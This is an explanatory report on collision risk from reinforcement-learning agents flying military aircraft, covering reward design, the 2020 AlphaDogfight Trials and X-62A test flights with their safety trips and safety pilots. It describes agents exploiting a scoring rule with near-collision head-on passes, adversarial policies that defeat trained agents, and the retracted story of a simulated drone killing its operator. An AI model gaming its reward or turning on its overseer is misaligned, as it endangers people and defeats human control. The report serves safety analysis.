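# Unexpected manoeuvres by learned agents in military aircraft and the risk of mid-air collision

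## Learned manoeuvres, contested airspace and how a collision can follow

Armed forces are beginning to fly aircraft whose manoeuvres a learned agent chooses. A learned agent is software that gets its rule for choosing actions from training rather than from a programmer. In 2020 such software beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights (Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, *AlphaDogfight Trials*), and since 2022 learned agents have also flown a real test jet, the X-62A. More such aircraft may follow, as the US Air Force wants more than a thousand autonomous drones to fly beside its crewed fighters (Pierron and Lahire, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*).

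A learned agent may choose a manoeuvre that the people responsible for it did not expect, and its aircraft may then collide with another nearby. Human pilots and hand-written autopilots can also cause mid-air collisions, so the questions here are what training adds to the hazard and which existing protections still work against it.

### How a policy comes about

At the centre of a learned agent is its policy: the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the aircraft senses into an action. Engineers produce it by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a numerical reward. The trials take place in a simulator. Many times a second the simulator gives the policy a description of the situation, the policy returns an action, the simulator works out where the aircraft goes next, and a formula scores the result. Over many thousands of simulated flights a training algorithm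 adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. The total is a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number just below 1, shrinks the rewards that lie further in the future.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes the training and real flights of a 2.9-kilogram propeller drone, far smaller than a fighter. Its task was to come within three metres of another drone, close enough for an explosive charge to destroy it. The policy takes in 114 numbers (38 readings, each from three moments half a second apart) and sets the throttle and control surfaces fifty times a second. The reward has seven terms. The drone gains points for closing the distance, intercepting early and keeping the target in the middle of the camera picture. It loses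 points for losing sight of the target, rotating fast, jerky control and meeting the airflow at so steep an angle that it might stall. The team also raised the discount factor γ from the usual 0.99 to 0.999 to encourage longer planning. At fifty steps a second, a reward then loses half its weight after about 14 seconds instead of 1.4.

The finished policy is a file of numbers and contains no readable rules such as "turn left if the target turns left". An engineer can compute the policy's command for a given situation, but the next situation depends on the wind, the target and the aircraft's own earlier commands. So engineers learn what a policy does mostly by running it.

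Running a learned policy does not always explain its behaviour. The interceptor swung its rudder from side to side hard enough to make the drone visibly yaw in level flight, and its designers never found out why. They suspected that the swinging helped the camera judge distance, but it continued unchanged with a perfect simulated camera. They also considered that it might help to find a lost target, act as an air brake, or be left over from an error in the simulator's physics, but the evidence counted against each idea. The swings did grow almost in proportion to the range that the policy received as input, even when the designers fed it a false range, so they could predict the behaviour but not explain it. They concluded that a neural network's behaviour "can be a black box to an extent".

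Some policies leave the control surfaces to other software. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a simulator for long-range air combat, the policy chooses a heading, an altitude, a speed and when to release a weapon, and separate controllers for each aircraft type carry out those choices. Such a policy can still send the aircraft somewhere nobody foresaw.

Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* that the hand-written enemies in fighter pilots' simulators are often too predictable and adapt poorly, and they offer learned ones as an alternative. But pilots want predictability from an aircraft flying alongside them.

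### What counts as unexpected

A manoeuvre is unexpected only relative to someone's prediction. The relevant predictions here are those of the controllers, meaning the people who launch the aircraft, supervise it or fly near it. The rudder swings were unexplained, but they were not unexpected in real flight because the team had already seen them in simulation. A manoeuvre can also be dangerous without surprising anyone. The interceptor, for example, flew at its target because its makers had trained it to.

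Three kinds of event are easy to confuse: surprising but safe manoeuvres, surprising and dangerous manoeuvres, and ordinary faults. Both kinds of surprising manoeuvre depart from the prediction, but a dangerous one takes the aircraft towards something it could hit. The difference may lie entirely in the surroundings, since the same hard turn is harmless in an empty sky and dangerous with a second aircraft alongside. An ordinary fault is the failure of a part, such as a stuck control surface, or of a piece of hand-written code. Investigators can look for the broken part and repair it, but after a surprising manoeuvre there may be no broken part, because the software ran exactly as its makers built it.

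### Four sources of surprise

A reward includes only the factors its designers thought of. An agent rewarded for closing on an enemy but not penalised for flying too close to a friendly aircraft may cross its own wingman's path. All seven terms of the interceptor's reward concern the drone and its target, so a third aircraft would not have affected it. The weight given to each term also matters. Earlier versions of the policy, with a milder stall penalty, swung the elevator back and forth up to its limits. The head-on gun attacks in the 2020 dogfights may also reflect something the reward left out.

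Surprises also come from the simulation gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real aircraft or sensors behave. An agent that practised with fifty sensor readings a second may turn too late when the real aircraft supplies only ten. Van Hamersveld and colleagues had a similar problem in their early test flights, which supplied 10 to 20 readings a second to a policy trained on 40 to 50. Matching the two rates was one of the keys to success. A gap does not always cause problems, though. A programming error made turning about twice as hard in their simulator as in reality, but the drone still intercepted its targets. The team had varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30 percent during training so that the policy would not depend on any one set of values. It is less reassuring that they found the error only after the flight tests had succeeded.

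For combat aircraft, the gap is probably widest in the sensors. The performance of military radar is usually secret, as Pierron and Lahire point out, so open research has to simplify it. In many earlier studies, the agent received its opponent's position directly.

Untested conditions are those outside an agent's training or tests. An agent whose training flights all stopped at interception may do something new once it has flown past the target. In three of six flights at a virtual target, which existed only as data, the interceptor did this by passing the target and then turning aggressively to get it back into view. When the virtual target moved, two of eight attempts ended with the drone steering away, probably because its tracking software had produced a distance far greater than any in training.

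An opponent can create such conditions on purpose. On the first flight against a real target, the drone's detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, the operators mistook it for the target, and the drone chased it normally. Training had included no false targets. The team lists birds, clouds and civilian aircraft among the things the detector might pick up, and a decoy would exploit the same weakness.

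The last source is two agents reacting to each other. On converging courses, they may both swerve to the same side, correct, and swerve together again. Pierron and Lahire explain that when several agents learn at once, each one's surroundings keep changing because the others' policies do. Many teams also use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. An aircraft with a different policy may react in ways that no copy did.

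There is little flight evidence on this point, partly for safety reasons. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pursuer and an evader trained in competition with each other. The real flight took place in an indoor arena of 8 by 8 by 5 metres. For safety, only the pursuer was a real quadcopter and the evader was simulated, so the two could not touch. The experimenters searched the logs afterwards for catches and collisions.

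### What contested airspace takes away

Contested airspace, in the broad sense, is airspace where an opponent can jam, deceive, intercept or shoot, and where aircraft may hide their own position. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021) divides airspace into three grades: permissive, with low risk to friendly aircraft; contested, with medium risk from enemy aircraft, air defences and electromagnetic warfare; and denied, with high risk and possibly heavy losses. An edition dated September 2025 has since replaced it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026). The grade matters less for collision risk than what information aircraft lose.

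Aircraft in contested airspace can lose satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* reports cases of both in combat. Drones are the most affected. The U.S. Air Force noted in 2021 that remotely piloted and small unmanned aircraft typically have no other source of navigation, and that planners rely on the precision of satellite navigation to fit many of them into small blocks of airspace. A drone with a spoofed signal can leave its block while its instruments show it still inside.

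Jamming can also cut data links, the radio channels that carry positions to other aircraft and commands from an operator. Crews may also hide by switching off their transponders, which answer a radar's query with the aircraft's identity. Cooperative traffic, meaning aircraft that normally share their position so that others can avoid them, must then be detected by other means. Even when an aircraft does reply, the reply may not be enough to identify it. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), electronic interrogation is the main means of identification, but crews should check the result against at least one other source.

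Positive control, the military form of air traffic control, requires controllers to locate and identify every aircraft in real time and to stay in continuous contact with it. NATO warns that electromagnetic and cyber attacks can degrade both controllers' view of the airspace and their communications. The fallback is procedural control, which separates aircraft by rules agreed beforehand. The U.S. Air Force considers it effective where traffic is sparse.

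Other aircraft are also harder to predict in contested airspace. Unlike an airliner, which holds its course, an enemy fighter turns to make its path hard to predict, and friendly aircraft turn in response. The U.S. Air Force warns in *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2025) that small drones are hard to detect and may carry no equipment for seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

In published research, little of this enters training. Pierron and Lahire found that many of the studies they reviewed assume perfect or near-perfect communication within a team, and concluded that nobody had yet evaluated the resulting algorithms under degraded or contested communications. Armed forces may have done so in secret.

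### From manoeuvre to collision

Suppose two aircraft fly side by side at the same speed, 150 metres apart, and a learned agent controls one of them. This example uses round figures and simple geometry to illustrate how quickly a collision can become unavoidable.

The sequence begins when the agent turns towards its neighbour with a sideways acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, about 3 g. Until then, the two tracks would never have met if extended in straight lines. The turn shrinks the gap by ½ × 30 × t² metres after t seconds and closes it completely after 3.2 seconds. The neighbouring pilot may see the turn or learn of it from a sensor or a shared position, but detecting it and deciding what to do both take time, leaving less than 3.2 seconds to escape.

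If the neighbour tries to escape by turning away, the acceleration it needs is

a + (at)² / (2(D − ½at²))

where a is the agent's acceleration, D the original gap and t the delay before the escape begins. A delay of one second calls for about 3.4 g. Two seconds call for about 5 g, and two and a half for more than 8 g, close to the most that a fighter and its pilot can stand. A climb or a dive may need less, provided that the other aircraft does not go the same way.

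The time between sighting another aircraft and colliding with it depends greatly on the direction of approach. Two jets flying head-on at 250 metres per second each have a closing speed of 500 metres per second, so a sighting at three kilometres leaves six seconds before impact. If one jet approaches the other from behind and is flying 50 metres per second faster, a sighting at the same distance leaves a minute.

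### The layers of protection

Six layers can break this chain, and each needs particular information.

1. Training. Designers can put a price on danger in the reward and place other aircraft in the simulator. They depend on knowing beforehand which situations will arise and how the real aircraft and sensors behave.

2. Test. Test teams look for bad manoeuvres before the agent shares the sky with anyone. They need conditions that resemble real use, and they need records. On one flight the interceptor turned away about 70 metres short of its target. A bad position estimate may have been the reason, but nobody had logged the estimates on that flight, so van Hamersveld and colleagues could not confirm it.

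3. Limits enforced in flight. Run-time assurance is a simpler, checked system that watches the complex controller and overrides it when a limit is near. A safety filter is a form of it that alters a command only as far as necessary. For limits on speed or acceleration, the aircraft's own instruments and a sound model of how it flies may be enough. A limit on where it may go depends on navigation.

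4. Collision avoidance. An automatic system predicts where two aircraft are heading and, if they are about to meet, starts a backup manoeuvre, an escape action that its designers prepared in advance. It needs the other aircraft's position and velocity, either from cooperative traffic or from its own sensors.

5. Human takeover. A safety pilot aboard a test aircraft, or an operator on the ground, can take control from the software. That person needs a view of both aircraft, a working control or radio link, and time. All three were there when the interceptor met real targets: in its three successful engagements the pilots of both drones, watching from the ground, took over to prevent an impact. The interceptor's pilot had to switch the agent off first, because his control sticks had no effect while it was on.

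6. Separation by procedure. Planners give each aircraft its own block of airspace, altitude or time, so that even a wild manoeuvre meets nobody. They do this before take-off, yet it is also what remains when the live information fails. It requires no knowledge of where the others are, but every aircraft must know its own position and the time, and must stay inside its block.

Several of the six layers rely on the same information, so they can fail together. One spoofed satellite signal can shift a safety filter's boundary, make a cooperative aircraft broadcast a false position and send a drone out of its block of airspace, while the operator's map shows nothing wrong.

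## The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

In 2019 and 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a competition in simulated air combat called the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning agent beat a human fighter pilot in all five of their fights. It did so largely by flying straight at its opponent, firing its gun and turning away at the last moment, which US pilots normally may not do in training. The trials show how a scoring rule can encourage such attacks, but because the combat was simulated, they cannot show how often the attacks would end in a collision.

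### How the competition worked

DARPA picked eight teams, including small companies, a university institute and Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the events, as its engineers describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Every fight was one against one, and both sides flew the same simulated F-16 with a gun as the only weapon.

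Lockheed Martin's team published the most detailed account of an entry, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). It reports that the proposals ranged from hand-written rules to agents that learned the whole task. The team's own learned agent moved the virtual stick, rudder and throttle fifty times a second.

The laboratory's practice opponents varied in difficulty. The simplest, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Scripted opponents selected a prepared response based on the state of the fight, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer would overshoot. The strongest were learned agents trained by self-play, with no human examples.

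For self-play, the laboratory kept a pool of frozen earlier versions of its agent. The newest version fought opponents drawn from the pool, with stronger ones chosen more often. Once it won often enough, the laboratory added a copy of it to the pool and began training the next version. The laboratory estimated each version's skill with Elo ratings, as in chess. An Elo rating measures an agent's skill relative to the opponents it has met.

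The teams fought the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020. The pandemic then lengthened the programme, and the teams fought each other in an extra practice round in May. The final ran from 18 to 20 August and was streamed live online. The teams fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four competed in a knockout, and the winner faced the pilot.

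### Five fights against a pilot

Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, won the knockout, beating Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final. Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning. The newsletter item *AI Versus Ace* gives the agent's experience as 4 billion dogfights, or roughly 12 years of combat, but that would mean about ten fights every second. The 4 billion probably counts control steps, which at ten a second would take 12 or 13 years.

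The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, was a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron won 5–0.

After four quick defeats, Banger changed his approach. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes him as saying, "The standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working." In the last fight he pulled up to 9 g and dived to 13,000 feet to draw the agent towards the ground. For a while the agent could not aim low enough to hit him. Within seconds it was behind him again, and he lost without firing a shot in any of the five fights.

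Five fights are a small sample. If two opponents were equally good, each would have about a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. But Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0, so luck is an unlikely explanation, and the agents' better information is a more plausible one.

The simulator gave each agent the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, along with the opponent's remaining health, all without sensor noise. The laboratory designed Banger's display to match this information, showing the enemy's range, relative altitude and closing speed, and enlarging its outline to make it easier to see. He still had to read a screen and move a stick, while the software received the data directly as numbers. The laboratory lists perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials. Pierron and Lahire add that the fights were symmetric, with identical aircraft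 on both sides, which limits the tactics that researchers can assess.

The rules did not allow the agents to learn during the tournament, which favoured the human pilot, Banger. He had watched the earlier rounds and could change his plan between fights, but five fights gave him little time to find a weakness.

### Straight at the opponent

Heron's agent turned towards its enemy as soon as a fight began. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), it flew directly at the other aircraft while firing and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. At the head-on closing speed of 500 metres per second from the earlier example, two aircraft close a 30-metre gap in 0.06 seconds.

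The scoring rule explains much of the appeal. Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone, 2 degrees wide, extending from its nose. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second as

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet. The formula applies from 3,000 feet down to 500 feet, and outside that range the damage is zero. At 3,000 feet an attacker therefore earned nothing, at 1,750 feet half the maximum rate, and at 500 feet the full rate.

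In a head-on pass with a closing speed of 500 metres per second, the aircraft cross this range in about a second and a half. If the attacker keeps its aim throughout, it does half of the damage in the last 0.45 seconds. The damage rate peaks at 500 feet, when impact is 0.3 seconds away. The cone is only about 5 metres across at that distance, roughly half the wingspan of an F-16, so the attacker must point its nose almost exactly at the other aircraft to do damage at the highest rate.

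The trials apparently had no penalty for mid-air collisions. Pope and colleagues describe three ways for a fight to end, and collision is not one of them: an aircraft lost all its health to gunfire, an aircraft lost by dropping below 1,000 feet, or 300 seconds ran out and the fight was a draw. On that description, a pass at 30 metres was treated the same as a pass at 300, and two aircraft could have flown through each other without penalty.

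The teams had much less reason to train their agents to avoid hitting the opponent than to avoid hitting the ground. The contest punished flying below an altitude limit, and Lockheed Martin's team put a penalty for it into the reward of every policy it used in the final. Agents still broke the limit at times, and one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day.

### The 500-foot limit

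The Center for Public Integrity reports that US pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly in practice fights. A US Air Force (1998) supplement for units in the Pacific gives the same distance, a "500 foot minimum attack range" for air-to-air training. The limit prevents accidents, but it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine.

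The limit comes from the US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), which sets out procedures for air-to-air and air-to-surface training by aircrew, air battle managers and other personnel. The edition in force during the final was six weeks old. The 2022 edition also requires the people in charge of exercises to plan adequate separation, and they may assign different times, areas or blocks of altitude. In combat, the division of airspace depends on an airspace control order and the priorities of the mission.

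Pilots at the final pointed out that Heron's passes would have violated these training regulations, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. The article notes that no such limits apply in a real dogfight.

### A flaw in the score or a sound tactic

The head-on attack may have been a product of bad scoring. The simulator did not penalise collisions, and no published description of it mentions debris. It also gave the agent exact positions at all times, and a pass at 30 metres is far safer when the agent has the other aircraft's exact position. With only ten readings a second, as the small interceptor sometimes had, two jets closing head-on would come 50 metres nearer between readings.

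The attack may also be a good tactic that people avoid because of how they train. A pilot who has spent years breaking off before 500 feet has little practice at fighting inside that distance, and an opponent without that habit can exploit this. Banger's remark about standard methods fits this explanation, as does the fact that the agents had no lives to protect. An air force might accept a higher risk of collision for an uncrewed aircraft than for a crewed one, particularly if the drone costs much less than the enemy fighter.

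The trials cannot show whether the head-on pass would be worth the risk in real combat, because the simulator left out collisions, debris and sensor errors. A better test would add these, repeat the fights with newly trained agents, and see whether they still chose the pass. Debris is a danger in war as well, which suggests that at least the closest passes would become less advantageous.

Even if the tactic is sound against an enemy, an agent that practises against human pilots in peacetime must keep its distance from them. It will not learn a 500-foot limit from a simulator that doesn't include one. Engineers have to build the limit into training or enforce it in flight. Enforcing it in flight became a practical question when learned agents later moved from simulators to the X-62A test jet.

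### Reward shaping

Agents are hard to train on the contest score alone. An untrained agent moves its controls more or less at random and may never get an opponent into a cone 2 degrees wide. If it never scores, the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which means adding smaller, more frequent rewards for behaviour they expect to lead to success, such as pointing closer to the enemy.

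The laboratory warned in its account that shaping tends to encourage "behaviors that are often unintended or not in the spirit of the game". Shaping also limits what an agent can discover, because the designers have already written part of the solution. The laboratory trained its own agents using self-play and a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts with easy ones and builds towards the real fight. A well-designed curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

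Lockheed Martin's entry relied heavily on reward shaping. It consisted of three learned policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. The reward for the Control Zone policy included a term for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it from there, which is how fighter pilots learn to attack. The team replaced this term in the rewards for the two Shooter policies with one that depended only on the angle between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. With this reward, both Shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

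The term that described the pilots' habit kept the agent behind its opponent. The head-on attack appeared once the team removed that term, so in this case it did not come from adding too much human advice. The Shooters' reward was arguably closer to the official score, which did not depend on the direction of the attack either. Heron's reward may have been quite different, but its agent was judged by the same official score.

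Control Zone had a penalty for coming within about 800 feet of its target. The team added it to stop the agent from overshooting, so it applied only when the agent was chasing from behind, and it fell to almost nothing in a head-on pass. Neither Shooter had such a penalty, nor did the policy that chose among the three.

The team had trained each of the three policies to stay above the altitude limit, but switching between them could still produce a path that went too low. The team therefore also penalised the policy that chose between them for flying low. Switching could similarly bring the aircraft too close to another, even if each of the three policies would keep clear of it when used alone.

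### What a collision has to cost

Suppose an agent can attack in two ways (the numbers here are invented). Over many fights, a head-on pass wins 70 percent, loses 25 percent and ends in a collision in 5 percent. A tail chase wins 60 percent, loses 20 percent and draws 20 percent. A win scores +1, a loss −1, and a draw or collision 0.

The head-on pass then has an average score of 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, and the tail chase has 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Training will favour the head-on pass, although one in twenty wrecks both aircraft. This preference is correct under the agent's reward, which scores a collision higher than a defeat.

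Suppose a collision carries a penalty of c. The head-on pass then scores 0.45 − 0.05c, which is below 0.40 only if c is greater than 1. The choice therefore changes only if the penalty for a collision is greater than the penalty for a lost fight. If the designer counts a collision as a loss, c equals 1 and the two scores are tied.

The rarer collisions are, the larger the penalty c must be. If the difference between wins and losses stays at 0.45 but only one pass in a hundred ends in a collision, c must exceed 5. If only one in a thousand does, c must exceed 50. Such a penalty is hard to set because the agent may learn little from a penalty it seldom receives in training, and a very large one may keep it from approaching an opponent at all.

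The right penalty for a collision also depends on the aircraft and what it is for. A collision involving a crewed fighter could kill two people, but for the interceptor drone in the previous section, hitting the target was close to the purpose of the flight. A reward designed for one aircraft can therefore be wrong for another, even if it was written correctly.

The well-known story of a simulated drone that killed its operator was a thought experiment, according to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator withheld permission to attack, the drone killed the operator so that it could go on scoring. After news outlets reported this as an experiment, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken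 and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story illustrates how a reward can go wrong, but it is not evidence that a military agent has behaved this way.

### What self-play and duels leave out

Self-play prepares an agent for opponents like the stored ones it trains against, but an agent with a high Elo rating can still be weak against other kinds. Researchers look for such weaknesses by freezing a finished agent and training a new one solely to beat it. The new agent's policy is called an adversarial policy.

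Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained simulated humanoid robots to beat an already trained opponent. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker and cross a line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of games. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 percent, with less than 3 percent as much training as the runner. It lay on the ground throughout and moved its limbs in ways that upset the runner's balance from a distance. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did far better against the adversarial blocker but worse against ordinary ones.

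Agents much stronger than the runner can also be vulnerable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human and learned largely by self-play. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by letting KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding it, a danger KataGo did not respond to until too late. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

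In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training it on positions from the known attack, repeating many rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these worked against attacks that researchers had already found, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to air combat. The researchers could play against a frozen copy of their target as often as they liked, whereas an enemy would first have to capture an agent or build a close imitation. An aircraft's movements are also more constrained than the placement of stones on a board. But an enemy does not need to win 97 percent of the time. Finding one flight pattern that makes the agent turn towards its own wingman may be enough.

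Lockheed Martin's own tests showed a milder form of the problem. The team trained its agent against thirty other opponents as well as earlier versions of itself. The agent the team entered in the final won all five fights against the human, but it lost 26 of 100 test fights against one of its own three component policies, the more cautious of the two Shooters. None of the three policies was best in every situation. Results depended on the opponent and the starting positions, so a 5–0 score against one person is weak evidence of how the agent would do against another opponent.

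The team also found a source of unexpected behaviour that no choice of opponent would have removed. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million when it ran on a different model of graphics processor. The team suspected differences in rounding. At fifty commands a second, these differences built up and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team responded by training the policies with less precise numbers, limiting inputs to six decimal places and commands to two. Anyone who tests an agent on one computer and flies it on another has to consider this effect.

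More recent research has made the fights more complicated without closing these gaps. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to fight in a simulated F-16 with missiles, a gun and countermeasures. The agent won 95 percent of fights against a simple scripted opponent and 77 percent against a learned one that could shoot back. The opponents stayed fixed during training and testing, so nobody trained a new one to exploit the finished agent. The reward favours staying behind the enemy and penalises being shot down, crashing at low altitude and using up weapons. The paper lists no separate penalty for hitting the other aircraft, even though the hardest fights begin with the two aircraft about to pass each other.

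A duel also involves no friendly aircraft. Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied missions with several aircraft in RAND's report RR-4311, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), a preliminary study of software that helps plan air missions. They compared several reinforcement-learning methods in a military simulator, and Pope and colleagues cite the study for its finding that agents can learn to cooperate. Such agents decide what each aircraft should do in a mission, which is a separate matter from whether two of the aircraft would keep a safe distance while manoeuvring hard. A fight between two lone F-16s could not test that either.

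## Learned agents flying the X-62A test jet, 2022 to 2026

Since December 2022, learned agents have flown the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. They have steered it through mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, away from simulated missiles and towards a real training jet. Nobody has publicly reported a collision, but on every flight a safety pilot sat in the cockpit and an automatic system could take control from the agent. The flights are therefore good evidence about agents with these safeguards, but much weaker evidence about how agents would fly without them.

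### Safety trips and safety pilots

The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has used the X-62A for more than two decades. The jet is also called VISTA, short for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, because its computers can make it handle like other types of aircraft. This also makes it convenient for testing learned agents in flight. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a Lockheed Martin engineer explains that an agent sends its commands to the real jet as if to a simulated model of it.

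The main protection is a set of automatic limits known as safety trips. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system monitors more than 200 limits and was proven in the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Unlike a safety filter, this form of run-time assurance ends the agent's control altogether.

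The jet received new computers and software in 2022, but its engineers did not change the safety system. Calspan, which supports the aircraft's operations, describes the unmodified system as the ultimate protection during tests. The safety pilot can also switch the experimental software off at any time.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for the dogfights, told The Air Current that every test up to then had carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. He also said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially", and then slowly improve. This delay matters little in an empty sky but could be dangerous near another aircraft.

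It is unclear how far the trips protect against a second aircraft, since enforcing a distance limit requires that aircraft's position. The War Zone lists mid-air collisions among the dangers that the trips guard against, but it describes the trips as part of the agents rather than as the much older system in the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a summary in which the Defense Department mentions new methods to train and test the agents' compliance with collision avoidance. Some of the protection against a collision may therefore have depended on the agents behaving as trained.

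### The first flights, December 2022

The first agents flew under two programmes, Air Combat Evolution (ACE) and an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) programme on long-range combat. DARPA began ACE in 2019 and ran the AlphaDogfight Trials under it. ACE's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the trials, in 2021.

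AFRL counts 12 flights across the two programmes between 1 and 16 December. Aerospace Testing International reports that the agents flew for more than 17 hours. ACE's agents flew the real jet in dogfights against simulated opponents, so they could not have hit one, but they did have to stay within the boundaries of the real airspace.

In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported that the flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal for a first move from simulation to flight. DARPA did not say what differed or by how much, so outsiders cannot tell whether the jet turned a little wider than expected or an agent chose a different manoeuvre.

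The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, Hefron told reporters (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The engineers added these rules before the live flights. The 2020 trials apparently lacked rules against collisions.

Engineers could swap agents in minutes, or fly an agent, change it in response to the data and fly it again within hours. An official of the laboratory's programme told AFRL that the safety trips made this possible. Because the trips do not depend on which agent is aboard, a new version can fly before anyone has much experience with it. By September 2023 the ACE team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, reprogramming the agents almost daily during its three test periods.

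### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. The fights took place over a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Officials withheld the results for national security reasons.

The testers worked up to the most dangerous geometry in stages. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own announcement, lists defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, then nose-to-nose engagements. This order makes sense as protection against a collision, because the human pursuer can see a defending agent ahead and largely controls the distance. Once the agent attacks, it controls much of the closing speed. In a nose-to-nose run the aircraft rush towards each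 other, and a mistake by either one can use up the space between them. The two jets came as close as 2,000 feet (610 metres), four times the 500 feet that US training rules normally require and twenty times the distance of the closest passes in the 2020 simulation.

Later flights brought the aircraft closer together. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat of the X-62A for an hour. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reports that the jet flew at more than 550 miles per hour, pulled 5 g and came within 1,000 feet of the other F-16. There had been about two dozen similar flights since the previous September.

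### The time left for a human takeover

The Air Force's announcement gives a speed of 1,200 miles per hour along with the 2,000 feet, but does not specify whose speed this was. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, which is hard to believe of a dogfight because even a 9 g turn at 1,200 miles per hour has a radius of more than three kilometres. The 1,200 miles per hour is more likely the closing speed of two aircraft each flying at about 600 miles per hour, which would fit the speed that Copp reports for the 2024 flight.

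A closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour is 1,760 feet per second. If the two jets are 2,000 feet apart and heading straight for each other, they collide after

2,000 / 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds.

Kendall has said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to do anything. Suppose that the safety pilot needs half a second to notice the danger, disconnect the agent and move the stick, and that the jet responds at once with 5 g of sideways acceleration. In the remaining 0.64 seconds, the jet moves about 10 metres, roughly its own wingspan. This estimate is optimistic, because a real aircraft must first roll and the safety pilot was not flying it a moment earlier. If the jets were 1,000 feet apart, as in the 2024 flight, and each flew toward the other at 550 miles per hour, the safety pilot would have 0.6 seconds in total.

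A straight collision course is the worst case. The 2,000 feet may instead have been the sideways distance at which the jets passed each other, and then an agent would have had to turn in much earlier to hit the other aircraft. With the 3 g turn from the first section's example, closing a sideways gap of 610 metres takes

√(2 × 610 / 30) ≈ 6.4 seconds,

so the fatal turn would begin with the jets about 3.4 kilometres apart. If the safety pilot reverses the turn with s seconds left, the aircraft miss each other by about 30 × s² metres. Keeping the usual 500 feet (152 metres) requires s to be at least 2.25. The pilot therefore has about four seconds from the start of the turn, again ignoring the time needed to roll.

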